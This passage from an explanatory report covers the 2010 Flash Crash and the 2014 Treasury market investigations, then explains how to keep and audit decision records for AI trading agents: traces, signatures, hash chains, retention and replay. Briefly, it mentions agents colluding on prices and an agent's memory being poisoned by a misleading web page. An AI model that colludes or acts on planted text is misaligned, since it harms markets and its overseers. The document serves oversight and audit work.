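| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | CME's automatic safeguard pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
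| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| About 2:45 to 3:00 | Some individual shares trade at absurd prices, including a penny and $100,000 |

Clock errors of a few milliseconds make no difference at this scale. The worst of the disruption in the E-mini came before most of the absurd share prices appeared. The staff counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices more than 60 per cent away from their value moments earlier. Yet over 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

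Records can be misaligned in time even when every clock is right. Quotes from the New York Stock Exchange were delayed in reaching the public price feed that afternoon. Nanex, a data company, pointed out that the feed timestamped them as they left the queue, so old quotes looked current. An auditor who used only the public feed would have concluded that traders were ignoring good prices, when those prices were no longer available.

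The third step, classification, reduces thousands of accounts to a few groups that behave in similar ways. Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun (2017), in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, did this with CME's records for 6 May and the three days before. An early version of the paper divided the 15,422 accounts that traded the contract on 6 May as follows:

| Group | Accounts | Typical behaviour |
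|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 16 | Trade very often and hold little |
| Other intermediaries | 179 | Buy and sell, holding little |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | Mostly buy, and end the day holding more |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | Mostly sell, and end the day holding less |
| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | Mix these patterns |
| Small traders | 6,880 | Trade only a few contracts |

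Classifying accounts by what they did during a disruption can be misleading. A market maker that buys during a crash and cannot find anyone to sell to will end the day with a large holding, so it could look like a fundamental buyer. Classifying accounts by their behaviour on earlier, ordinary days is safer.

To track positions, the investigator subtracts each group's sales from its purchases, minute by minute. The results can differ greatly from trading volume. In the 15 seconds before CME's pause, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 E-mini contracts, about 49 per cent of the total, but their combined holding rose by only about 200. They were mostly passing contracts back and forth, which the SEC and CFTC staff called a "hot potato" effect. By contrast, between 2:32 and 2:45, fundamental sellers sold over 80,000 contracts more than they bought, while fundamental buyers bought only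 about 50,000 more than they sold.

### Testing the explanations

The joint report focused mainly on the program selling 75,000 contracts. It was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly this used up the order. If 100,000 contracts had traded in the last minute, the program would aim to sell 9,000. When high-frequency traders passed contracts among themselves, volume rose and the program sold faster, although there was no new demand from investors. The whole order on 6 May took about 20 minutes. The same investor had made a sale of this size before, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours.

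CME objected to this account the day after the report appeared. It argued that the investor's order was a normal hedge, that it made up less than 9 per cent of volume while it was being carried out, and that more than half of the contracts were sold as the market recovered. The joint report's figures are consistent with the last point, since the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and had 40,000 left to sell. If selling alone had caused the fall, it is hard to see why the price rose while the selling continued. CME's pause may have given buyers time to return, but the records cannot show what would have happened without the pause or without the order.

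The positions of high-frequency traders are evidence against another theory, that they started the crash. At their highest, the group's combined holdings were only a few thousand contracts, far fewer than investors sold that afternoon. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. In the early version of their paper, they nevertheless concluded that these traders had made the volatility worse, a conclusion Aldridge repeats. In the published version, they put more weight on the unchanged pattern. The two findings are compatible, since a strategy that is harmless on an ordinary day may do damage when large investors are all selling. Between 2:41 and 2:44, for example, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, competing with the large seller for the remaining buyers.

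In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his family's home in west London, with spoofing the market with orders he intended to cancel. According to the charges, on 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, he ran a program that kept several large sell orders a few steps above the best price and moved them as the market moved, so that other traders saw heavy selling pressure but could rarely buy from him. For more than two hours these orders totalled $170 million to $200 million, and at times they made up 20 to 29 per cent of all the sell orders in the book. The program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times.

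The joint report had not mentioned him. The evidence had been in CME's order records since 2010, but investigators had to look for one trader's cancelled orders among millions.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention. His plea established that he had manipulated the market over several years, but no court had to decide whether he caused the crash. A direct role is doubtful because he switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall, so its orders were not in the book when the market was at its weakest. The CFTC claimed only that he had contributed to the imbalance between buyers and sellers beforehand. This is plausible, although nobody can say how many buyers he had deterred.

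Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, studied the connection between markets. The E-mini and a fund called SPY both follow the S&P 500. Normally, if heavy selling makes the E-mini cheaper than SPY, traders buy the E-mini and sell SPY until the gap closes, so buyers of SPY help absorb selling in the E-mini. They found that this trading broke down about a minute before the crash. From then on, the large seller relied mainly on buyers in the E-mini market, and each sale could move the price further.

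Their account helps explain why an order of this size had an effect out of proportion to its share of volume. It also passes a basic timing test. A signal travelling at the speed of light takes about 4 milliseconds to get from CME's computers near Chicago to the share exchanges' computers in New Jersey, so timing errors of a few milliseconds could easily reverse the recorded order of individual trades, but they could not produce a breakdown that lasted a minute. The breakdown came first, but that does not prove it was the cause. The traders who normally closed the gap may have stopped because they distrusted the prices or feared that exchanges would cancel their trades, in which case the breakdown was an effect of the earlier turmoil.

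Investigators used the records to establish the order of the main events to within seconds, the size and instructions of the largest sale, and how little high-frequency traders held. Only five years later did they establish that Sarao's orders were also in the book. How much the sale, the high-frequency traders and Sarao's orders each contributed to the fall is still disputed, because that depends on what the market would have done without each of them.

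### The Treasury market on 15 October 2014

Four years later, a similar investigation of US government bonds did not find even a leading candidate for the cause. On 15 October 2014 the yield on the ten-year Treasury note, the annual return to an investor who buys it at the current price, moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. it fell by 0.16 percentage points and climbed back. Because a bond's price rises when its yield falls, the note's price rose by more than 1 per cent and then fell back, in one of the world's most heavily traded markets and with no obvious news.

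The US Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the SEC and the CFTC published *Joint Staff Report: The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015) nearly nine months after that date. They had detailed records of trading in Treasury futures, as well as records from the main electronic platforms on which banks and specialist trading firms trade Treasury notes. The staff could identify participants in both markets, so they could follow the same steps as in 2010.

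The timeline began with weak US retail sales figures at 8:30, which made investors expect lower interest rates. Yields fell, as they normally would after such news. The sudden move came an hour later, at 9:33, so the figures alone do not explain it. During that hour the number of orders waiting in the books fell sharply, which let later trades move the price more easily.

The staff classified the participants and found that trading firms using their own money, many of them high-frequency, accounted for more than half of the volume. These firms kept quoting during the twelve minutes but offered smaller quantities, while banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or briefly stopped quoting. Buyers initiated most trades as the price rose, and sellers initiated most as it fell. Some of the volume came from firms trading with themselves, which can happen when one firm runs several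 programs independently of one another. An auditor who counted each program as a separate participant would mistake these for trades between independent firms.

No account stood out the way the seller of 75,000 contracts did in 2010. The staff concluded that no single cause was apparent in the data. They pointed to several conditions that probably combined: a change in investors' view of the world economy, their existing positions, the shortage of waiting orders, and changes in who was buying and who was quoting. The evidence shows all of these conditions, but most had also occurred on days when nothing unusual followed.

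The records also left out most trades between banks and their customers, which took place away from the platforms. If a pension fund or hedge fund had asked its bank to buy a large quantity of notes that morning, the investigators would have seen the bank's purchases on a platform but not the customer's request. Since July 2017, brokers have had to report their Treasury trades, including those with customers, to FINRA. These reports narrow the gap, but they cover only completed trades, not the waiting orders whose disappearance the staff thought important.

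## Recording an agent's decision so that it can be explained later

The investigators of the Flash Crash could ask trading firms why they had withdrawn their quotes, but an auditor can't rely on questioning a language-model agent in the same way. The model retains nothing of a request after answering it, unless the software around it saves a copy, and if asked about a decision months later, it generates a new answer rather than recalling its reasons. The agent's owner therefore has to save the evidence in a decision record when the decision is made.

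### The fields of a decision record

The table shows a completed record for the executive's agent from the earlier example, just after the executive has moved £200,000 to an account the agent doesn't monitor. The details are invented.

| Field | Question it answers | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Which decision, and when? | D4471, 10:02:07 to 10:02:16 |
| Agent and version | Which program decided, and for whom? | Agent PF12, version 3.2, client C88 |
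| Model | Which model produced the answer? | Requested "Model L"; "Model L, 14 September" answered |
| Instructions | What was its task? | "Keep my employer shares below 25%", with the supplier's standing instructions in full |
| Input | What did it see? | Employer shares £249,000 (50,000 at £4.98); other assets £551,000 |
| Memory | What did it carry over from earlier decisions? | "Client prefers few trades", saved in decision D3120 |
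| Tool calls and results | What did it look up or do? | Read balance: £800,000. Calculate share: 31.1%. Send order: accepted |
| Sampling settings | How much did chance matter? | Temperature 0.2, seed 771 |
| Action probabilities | What else might it have done? | Not available from the model's supplier |
| Stated reason | How did it explain the action? | "Selling 10,000 shares brings the holding to 24.9%" |
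| Limits | What could it do without permission? | Sales up to £60,000 a day; check passed |
| Human involvement | Did a person approve? | No approval needed below £60,000 |
| Action and order identifier | What did it do, and where is the order? | Sell 10,000 at £4.98 or more; broker's order B912 |

The last field links this record to the market's audit trail, where the auditor can use B912 to find the executions. The input field explains the sale. If the previous day's record shows the same shares making up 24.9 per cent of a £1 million portfolio, the auditor can see that the removal of £200,000 triggered the sale, not a change in the share price. The auditor can then ask the executive why they moved the money.

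The input field has to hold the data the agent used. If it holds only a pointer to the bank's system, an auditor who follows the pointer a year later will find the balance at that time instead of the one the agent saw. The record also has to identify the source of each saved memory. An agent might have copied "client wants no sales before the results" from the client's own message or from a web page that someone wrote to mislead it. The auditor can find out which if the record includes the number of the decision that saved the note.

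The model's name can also mislead. Anderson (2026), a lawyer writing about enforcement, points out that the underlying model may change behind the same interface. The table therefore records both the model the agent requested and the version that answered.

The sampling settings matter because a language model chooses its words partly by chance. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a small piece of text) and then picks one. The temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely token, and the seed is the starting number for the random choices. Some suppliers also return the token probabilities. These are not the probabilities of actions, because different texts, such as "sell 10,000 shares" and "reduce the holding by 10,000", can have the same effect.

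The "human involvement" entry needs more than a yes or no. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, distinguishes four arrangements in its 2026 guidance, which Mondaq summarises. With a human in control, the system only makes recommendations. With a human in the loop, it acts if a person approves, and with a human on the loop, it acts unless a person objects. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes. If the entry were only "reviewed by J. Smith", the auditor couldn't tell whether Smith had approved the sale or failed to object to it. A better entry would give the arrangement, what Smith saw and how long Smith took, because an approval half a second after a long proposal appeared is poor evidence that anybody read it.

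Even a full record does not completely explain an agent's decision. Yiannis Antoniou, a consultant interviewed about investment firms in A-Team Insight's *The Missing Audit Trail in Agentic Workflows*, said firms can trace what agents do but have no universal way of saying why they did it. An agent's stated reason is text that the model generated, and auditors need separate tests to determine whether they can trust it.

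### Records for a reinforcement-learning agent

A reinforcement-learning agent has no written instructions and gives no reasons for its decisions. Its goal is set by a reward formula, usually profit, so the record must include that formula. If a designer had added a bonus for high prices across the whole market, the resulting collusion would have been instructed, not emergent.

The strategy itself also has to be in the record, and it may change after every round. In the standard simulated market, Calvano and colleagues let each of two sellers choose among 15 prices and remember the last price that each seller charged. There are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of last prices. The agent keeps a table with an estimated value for each of its 15 prices in each of these situations, which makes 3,375 numbers. After each round it updates one of them:

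new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × (profit + d × best value in the next situation)

Here a is the speed of learning and d is the weight on future profit. Suppose a is 0.15, d is 0.95, the old value is 6.00, the seller earns 0.304, and the best value in the next situation is 6.10. The new value is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.304 + 0.95 × 6.10), or about 6.015.

An auditor who has the starting table, the update rule, and every round's prices and profits can recompute the agent's strategy at any point. If one round is missing, later values may also be wrong, because each update uses earlier ones. Saving the whole table every 10,000 rounds limits how far such errors spread and takes only about 27 kilobytes each time. Larger agents store their strategy in a neural network, where one update can change millions of numbers. Recomputing the network requires the random seeds and the training data in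 their exact order, and even then, differences in how chips round numbers can change the result. Firms that use these agents therefore need to save complete copies of the network more often.

Action probabilities are much easier to record here than for a language model. They are also more useful, because learning agents deliberately try unusual actions to see what those actions earn. Suppose a seller's agent cuts its price from 1.70 to 1.66. If the agent had given 1.66 a probability of 0.9, the cut was its preferred move, but if the probability was 0.01, the cut was probably an experiment. An auditor checking whether sellers punish each other's price cuts needs to know which cuts were random.

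### Linking the steps of a task

One task often produces several decisions. The executive's agent might decide that a sale is necessary and leave the timing to an execution agent. A trace is the linked decision records of one task as it passes through several agents and tools. Each step has its own identifier, the identifier of the step that started it (its parent), and a trace identifier that all the steps share:

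| Step | Trace | Step identifier | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio agent starts its daily check | T50 | A1 | None |
| Portfolio agent reads the balance | T50 | A2 | A1 |
| Portfolio agent calls the execution agent | T50 | A3 | A1 |
| Execution agent reads the order book | T50 | A4 | A3 |
| Execution agent sends order B912 | T50 | A5 | A3 |

An auditor who starts with the order can follow the parents from A5 to A3 to A1, and a search for T50 also finds the balance in A2. The links show which step started which, but not which information mattered. The balance led to the sale, although A2 is not the parent of any other step.

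Many firms record steps like these in a format from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity. OpenTelemetry calls each step a span. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define names for operations such as invoking an agent, executing a tool and retrieving data, and fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the temperature and the seed. According to the conventions, a seed only makes an identical result more likely. The requested model and the model that answered have separate fields. In the documentation's example, these contain "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" respectively.

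The fields that matter most to an auditor, the agent's instructions and input messages, are "opt-in", so software that follows the conventions leaves them out unless the firm turns them on. The executive's balance would reach the model in one of those messages, so a default trace would omit the £800,000 that explains the sale. It would show that the agent had read a balance and called an execution agent, with the names of the models and the number of tokens.

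The default is reasonable because prompts often contain personal data. A-Team Insight's article notes that firms need masking, access controls and retention policies for the traces. But masking can destroy evidence. Replacing the executive's name with C88 does no harm to the record, while blanking out the balance makes it nearly useless. A firm could instead encrypt the balance and release the key only for an investigation.

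As of April 2026, the agent conventions still had the status "Development" and had been changing quickly. Greptime (2026), a database company, listed changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, so a search under the new name finds nothing in older records. Version 1.41 separated calls to agents on remote services from calls to agents within the same program. OpenTelemetry also says that existing software using version 1.36 or earlier should not switch by default, so two agents could report in different formats on the same day. Each record should therefore include the version of the conventions it follows.

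Even the provider field is only a best guess. Many suppliers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the logging software may be unable to identify which one is running the model. OpenTelemetry suggests checking the model names and the server's address as well. The fields for an agent call are also general, with none for an exchange's order number, so a trading firm has to add B912 itself.

### When a task passes to another firm's agent

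Suppose the execution agent belongs to a second firm and asks a third firm's agent for a price forecast. The forecast is wrong, and the shares sell for £4.70. The trace identifier T50 travels with the request to the second firm, but that firm's software may ignore it or start a new trace, T907, because the firm doesn't want outsiders' identifiers in its logs. The first firm's records end with "sell 10,000 shares" and resume with "sold at £4.70". The second firm has a record of its request for the forecast, and only the third firm knows how its agent produced the forecast. A search for T50 then won't find all three parts of the record, and the first firm may not know that the third was involved.

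Srinivasan argues in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that this gap undermines liability law. A court dividing blame among three companies needs to know what passed between their agents. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't settle which of several companies is responsible. She wants regulators to require a log of every handoff that records which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Her claim that most of these handoffs now go unlogged is plausible, but she offers no survey to support it.

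The Consolidated Audit Trail has solved a similar problem for orders by making the broker and the exchange report the same route identifier. An auditor could match agents' messages in the same way if both firms logged the number and full text of each message. If the second firm later claimed that its instructions were to sell "at any price", the auditor could compare its copy with the first firm's. If the copies differed, the auditor would still have to find out which was genuine.

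Digital signatures can settle that. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. If the first firm's agent signs "sell 10,000 at £4.98 or more", the second firm can't alter the price without making the signature invalid. Signatures also make an agent's identifier more useful, because anyone can type "PF12" into a message but only the holder of PF12's secret key can sign as PF12. Somebody trustworthy still has to confirm whose key it is. According to Srinivasan, who regards identity as the foundation for everything else, the US standards agency NIST made agent identity and authentication a priority of the AI Agent Standards Initiative it announced in February 2026. If an agent is unidentified, a court can't tell whom to hold responsible from even a perfect log of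 its actions.

### Signed mandates

A signature can also show what a person authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates for purchases that agents make. An intent mandate records what the user wants and under what conditions, and lets the agent buy when the user isn't present. A cart mandate fixes the exact goods and price. A payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent took part.

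Suppose the buyer of the used machine signs an intent mandate authorizing an agent to buy one for up to $900 by Friday. On Thursday the agent agrees to pay $820. An auditor can confirm from the signature, the date and the price that the agent acted within its authority. If the agent had paid $950, the buyer could use the mandate to prove that the agent exceeded its limit. Without the mandate, the buyer and the agent's supplier might argue over whether the limit was $900.

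The mandate doesn't show why the agent settled on $820, or whether the agent could have paid $750. It also contains the buyer's limit. A seller's agent that could read the limit would ask for the full $900, so in a negotiation the mandate should go to a neutral platform or the buyer's bank. Anyone who steals the buyer's key can also sign a valid mandate.

The protocol covers purchases and payments, not orders on an exchange, but a broker could use the same method. The executive could sign "keep my employer shares below 25%", and software could check each sale against that rule. The executive could also sign an instruction to manage the shares "prudently". The signature would prove that they gave the instruction, but no program could use the instruction to check whether selling 10,000 shares was prudent.

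### Making alterations detectable

A firm that fears a fine has a motive to change its records. Hash chaining makes this detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different code. In a chained log, the firm computes each record's hash from the record's text together with the previous record's hash. With invented and shortened hashes:

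| Record | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Balance £1,000,000; no trade | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Balance £800,000; sell 10,000 shares | 7c1e | 4f90 |
| 3 | Balance £800,000; no trade | 4f90 | b25a |

If the firm later changes the balance in record 2 to £900,000, the auditor will recompute the hash as e913, which doesn't match the 4f90 stored in record 3. Deleting record 2 also breaks the chain, because the hash in record 3 doesn't match record 1.

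The firm could hide the change by quickly recomputing every later hash. To prevent this, it has to give the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. If an exchange or regulator receives b25a at 11:00, the firm can't rewrite the first three records without producing a hash that differs from b25a. The outsider doesn't have to see any private data, because the hash alone doesn't reveal the records. The firm can still change records written since the last deposit, so if it deposits a hash once a day, it could rewrite that day's records before the next deposit.

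The chain proves that nobody altered the records after the deposit, but not that they were complete or true when the firm wrote them. If the firm writes a false balance of £900,000, the chain preserves it. If the firm never records a decision, the chain shows no break.

Auditors can find some of these omissions by comparing the log with other evidence. If the broker has order B913 but no decision record mentions it, a record is missing. If an agent should decide once a second, a complete log for one day has 86,400 records. Auditors can also compare the share prices recorded as inputs with the exchange's data. These checks are weakest for decisions not to trade, since a firm can fill a gap with an invented "no trade" record and no order will contradict it.

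### What to keep, and what it costs

Suppose a firm runs 1,000 agents, and each makes one decision a second using 80 kilobytes of context, meaning the instructions, data and memory it sends to the model. The firm then produces 80 megabytes of context a second, which is about 6.9 terabytes a day, or 2,500 terabytes a year.

At an illustrative storage price of $20 per terabyte per month, keeping one day's records costs about $138 a month, and keeping a full year's costs about $50,000 a month. A firm that can afford to run language-model agents at this rate can also afford to store their input, because running the agents would cost far more. Eighty kilobytes of English text is about 20,000 tokens, so even at 10 cents per million tokens, the firm would pay roughly $173,000 a day for the models to process all of their input.

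Much of the context also repeats. If 72 of the 80 kilobytes are standing instructions and old messages, the firm can store each repeated passage once and put its hash in the later records. Each decision then adds only 8 kilobytes of new context, and the daily total falls to about 0.7 terabytes. But losing one shared passage would damage every record that refers to it.

Anderson argues that firms have to prioritise because the records are so voluminous and not every interaction carries the same risk. The main alternatives to keeping everything are to keep a sample or to keep recent records temporarily. For the firm above:

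| Method | Storage | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 6.9 terabytes a day | Nothing, but the firm holds more sensitive data |
| Keep a random 1% | 69 gigabytes a day | Any given decision, with 99% probability |
| Keep every decision that led to an order, and 1% of the rest | 138 gigabytes a day if 1 decision in 100 leads to an order | Most decisions not to trade |
| Keep the last 30 minutes, and save them when an alert fires | 144 gigabytes, plus what alerts save | Anything older, and everything if no alert fires |

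A random sample is good for estimating averages, such as how often agents exceed their instructions, but poor for investigating a particular trade. It also breaks up traces. If five agents handle a task and each independently keeps 1 per cent of its decisions, the chance of keeping the whole task is 1 in 10 billion. The agents should choose once whether to keep a trace and pass that choice along. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that can matter for this choice at the start of a step: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. None of them shows whether the agent is about to place a large order. To keep all the important traces, the firm has to hold each one until the task ends and then decide whether to keep it.

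A rolling buffer suits sudden failures. If an agent sends 500 orders in a second, an alert can save the records from the half hour before the burst. The buffer works much less well for misconduct that nobody notices at the time. Investigators found Sarao's cancelled orders because CME had kept them for years. A 30-minute buffer would have erased them on the day of the crash unless an alert had saved them. Two sellers' agents that learn over several months to avoid competing might also never set off an alert.

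The best compromise depends on what the auditor may later need to test. For sudden errors on an exchange, a record of every order and a buffer may be enough. For suspected collusion, the firm also needs records of the rounds in which agents did not change their prices.

### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rules on logs, but they apply only to systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to automatically record, throughout their lifetime, events that help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For most systems, it doesn't specify which fields to record, so it doesn't require the full input or the stated reason. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Regulated financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial law already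 requires.

Most trading agents fall outside these articles. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance, but not trading securities or setting prices in shops. An agent that trades shares and also decides which customers may borrow money could fall under the rules for its lending decisions. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for uses on this list until 2 December 2027. Six months is also a short minimum for market investigations, since the report on the Treasury market took nearly nine.

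IOSCO covers trading more directly but creates no duties for firms. Its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets*, issued on 25 May 2026, offers national regulators "non-binding, non-prescriptive" tools for supervising every type of AI system, including agents, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). Mondaq's summary lists record-keeping among the toolkit's focus areas and quotes a warning that an agent may pursue its goal by "engaging in collusive behaviors" with other systems. IOSCO then launched a survey on how firms handle governance, disclosure, record-keeping and reporting. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026) invited responses until 26 June.

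The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its findings on firms' use of AI, *AI in financial services*, on 19 October 2026. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in auditability and documentation. The findings create no new rules, but firms have to apply the existing ones in proportion to the risk.

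On 24 November the regulator followed with expectations specifically for agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* quotes the regulator: "We expect you to demonstrate that you understand the systems you use". Firms also have to understand how autonomous those systems are and which controls they need. A firm would struggle to demonstrate this for a past trade without something like a decision record. A firm remains responsible when it relies on an outside supplier, so its contract should give it access to the model's version history and any logs the supplier holds.

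Few UK firms let agents trade alone so far. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 196 firms, of which 105 answered in full. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reported that 80 per cent of the 105 had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reported that only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy, and that fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to take actions such as executing trades, even counting planned deployments. The results cover only the firms that responded and exclude retail customers who run their own agents.

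The FCA also plans a framework for agents in finance that covers identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. It has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Suppose the executive's agent misreads a balance and tries to sell all 50,000 shares, and the £60,000 limit blocks the order. The order never reaches the exchange, so the market's audit trail has no record of the mistake. The firm can report the mistake only if it keeps records of the decisions that its own controls stopped.

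## Replaying decisions and checking the reasons agents give

With a good decision record, an auditor can replay an agent's decision by running the agent again on its recorded inputs to see whether it acts the same way. In a counterfactual replay, the auditor changes one input or action to see what difference it makes. Replay comes close to returning the agent to the original decision with no memory of what happened next, which an auditor can't do with a human trader.

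### Replaying one sale

Suppose a fund's agent holds 10,000 shares in a retailer. At 10:01 it reads ten headlines, one of which says that the retailer has lost its main supplier. It also sees that the shares have fallen from £5.00 to £4.85 since the market opened, and it sells all of them. To find out whether the headline or the price fall led to the sale, the auditor would:

1. Load the same model version, instructions, memory, settings, headlines and prices.
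2. Disconnect the live tools. When the agent asks for a balance, the software returns the recorded one, and when the agent sends an order, the software notes it but sends nothing to the broker.
3. Rerun the unchanged decision many times and count the sales.
4. Remove the headline, leave everything else alone, and rerun the decision as many times again.
5. Put the headline back and do the same for the price fall, then remove both.

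With invented results for 200 reruns of each version:

| Input | Sales in 200 reruns | Probability of selling |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 168 | 84% |
| Headline removed | 60 | 30% |
| Price fall removed | 80 | 40% |
| Both removed | 20 | 10% |

Removing the headline lowers the probability of selling by 54 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 46 to 62. If the auditor had rerun each version only 20 times and found the same percentages, the interval would be about 28 to 80.

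Removing the headline lowers the probability by 54 points and removing the price fall lowers it by 44, a total of 98, but removing both lowers it by only 74. The two effects overlap because each input matters more when the other is present. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, handles the same problem for the steps of a task with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages an item's effect over every order in which the items could be added. Here, adding the headline raises the probability from 10 to 40 per cent when the price has not fallen and from 30 to 84 per cent when it has, an average of 42 points. The same calculation gives the price fall 32 points, and the two add up to 74. Shah tested the method on an artificial agent that failed only if two steps both went wrong. It assigned those steps 0.44 and 0.45 of a total effect of 0.91, and almost nothing to a third, irrelevant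 step.

How the auditor removes an input can also affect the agent's decision. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of search agents, deletes one of ten search results and reruns the agent from that point. This is safe because a list of nine results still looks normal. The auditor can delete the headline in the same way. But if the auditor deleted the share price, the agent might hold because it had no price, so it is better to replace £4.85 with £5.00. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects deleting whole steps for this reason, and forces a different action or observation instead. Shah's tool can also swap the model. If a different model sells just as often on the same inputs, the fund's choice of supplier probably had little to do with the sale.

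Simpler agents need far fewer reruns. A rule-based agent always does the same thing with the same input. For a reinforcement-learning agent with a saved table, the auditor can calculate the probability of each action directly.

### Why replay does not show how the market would have answered

The 54 points apply to one agent's decision at 10:01, with the price at £4.85. They don't mean that the agent would have had a 30 per cent chance of selling if the retailer had kept its supplier, because a replay changes what one agent sees but not the earlier trades of others. Other traders may have read the same headline and pushed the price down. If so, keeping the supplier would have prevented both the headline and the fall, and the agent's chance of selling would have been closer to the 10 per cent in the last row.

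The same difficulty arises after the sale. Suppose the agent's order pushed the price down to £4.78, two other agents then sold, and the price reached £4.60. If the agent holds in a replay, the recorded price still falls to £4.60. An auditor who continued the replay to 10:05 would show the agent prices that reflected a sale it hadn't made. To continue the replay past the sale accurately, the auditor needs a model of the other traders, or copies of their agents. Researchers can copy every agent in a simulated market, but on a real exchange the agents belong to competing firms. The investigators of the Flash Crash faced the same limit.

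### Why a language model may not repeat itself

Random sampling is the most familiar reason a replayed decision can differ from the original. Reusing the recorded seed repeats the random draws, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that it doesn't remove numerical differences in the calculations before the draw. Hosted models can give different answers to the same request even at a temperature of 0, which removes the random draw.

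The numerical differences come from rounding. A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different results for 1,000 + 4 + 4, depending on the order in which it adds the numbers. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of such additions.

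*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains that a model can respond differently to the same input and settings because the load on the server varies. A common explanation had been that parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order, but the same calculation on the same batch of data normally gives identical results. A server handles several customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers. With one request in the batch, the chip computes (a + b) + (c + d), but with four requests it adds a, b, c and d in turn. Because of rounding, the two totals can differ in the last digit. If "sell" and "hold" are almost equally likely, that difference can decide between them, and everything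 the model writes afterwards may be different. The fund's agent could therefore sell on a busy morning and hold on a quiet one.

A supplier may also have retired the model version that made the decision, and replaying the decision on a successor shows only how the successor behaves. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, used dated versions of OpenAI's models for most of their experiments, but in eleven early runs they requested a model only by its general name, which doesn't fix the version. Firms that run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, can keep the exact version by storing a copy of the files with the decision records.

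Tran and Yu also measured how often identical copies of a simulated trading market produce the same orders. They paused the market, copied it along with each agent's history and random seeds, and let both copies continue without intervening. With Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model they ran on their own servers, the two copies' orders were identical in 94 to 98 per cent of calls. With GPT-5.4-nano, which they reached through OpenAI's interface, the figure was 23 to 45 per cent. OpenAI's interface accepts a seed but doesn't guarantee that reusing it will reproduce the same output.

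These percentages cover several periods after the copying, and one early difference changes the market history that both agents see from then on, so they don't measure how often an identical request gets an identical answer. The comparison also counts orders for 0.50 and 0.51 units as a disagreement. And the two models differ in more than where they run, so the gap can't all be due to the interface. But the gap is wide enough that a single failed replay, in which a hosted model holds where the record shows it sold, is very weak evidence that the firm falsified the record.

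Shah recommends reporting the share of reruns that reproduce the recorded action. In the example above, that share is 84 per cent. If the agent never sold in 200 reruns, the true chance of a sale would probably be below 1.5 per cent. The auditor should then suspect that an input is missing, that the model has changed, or that somebody has altered the record.

### Making answers repeatable

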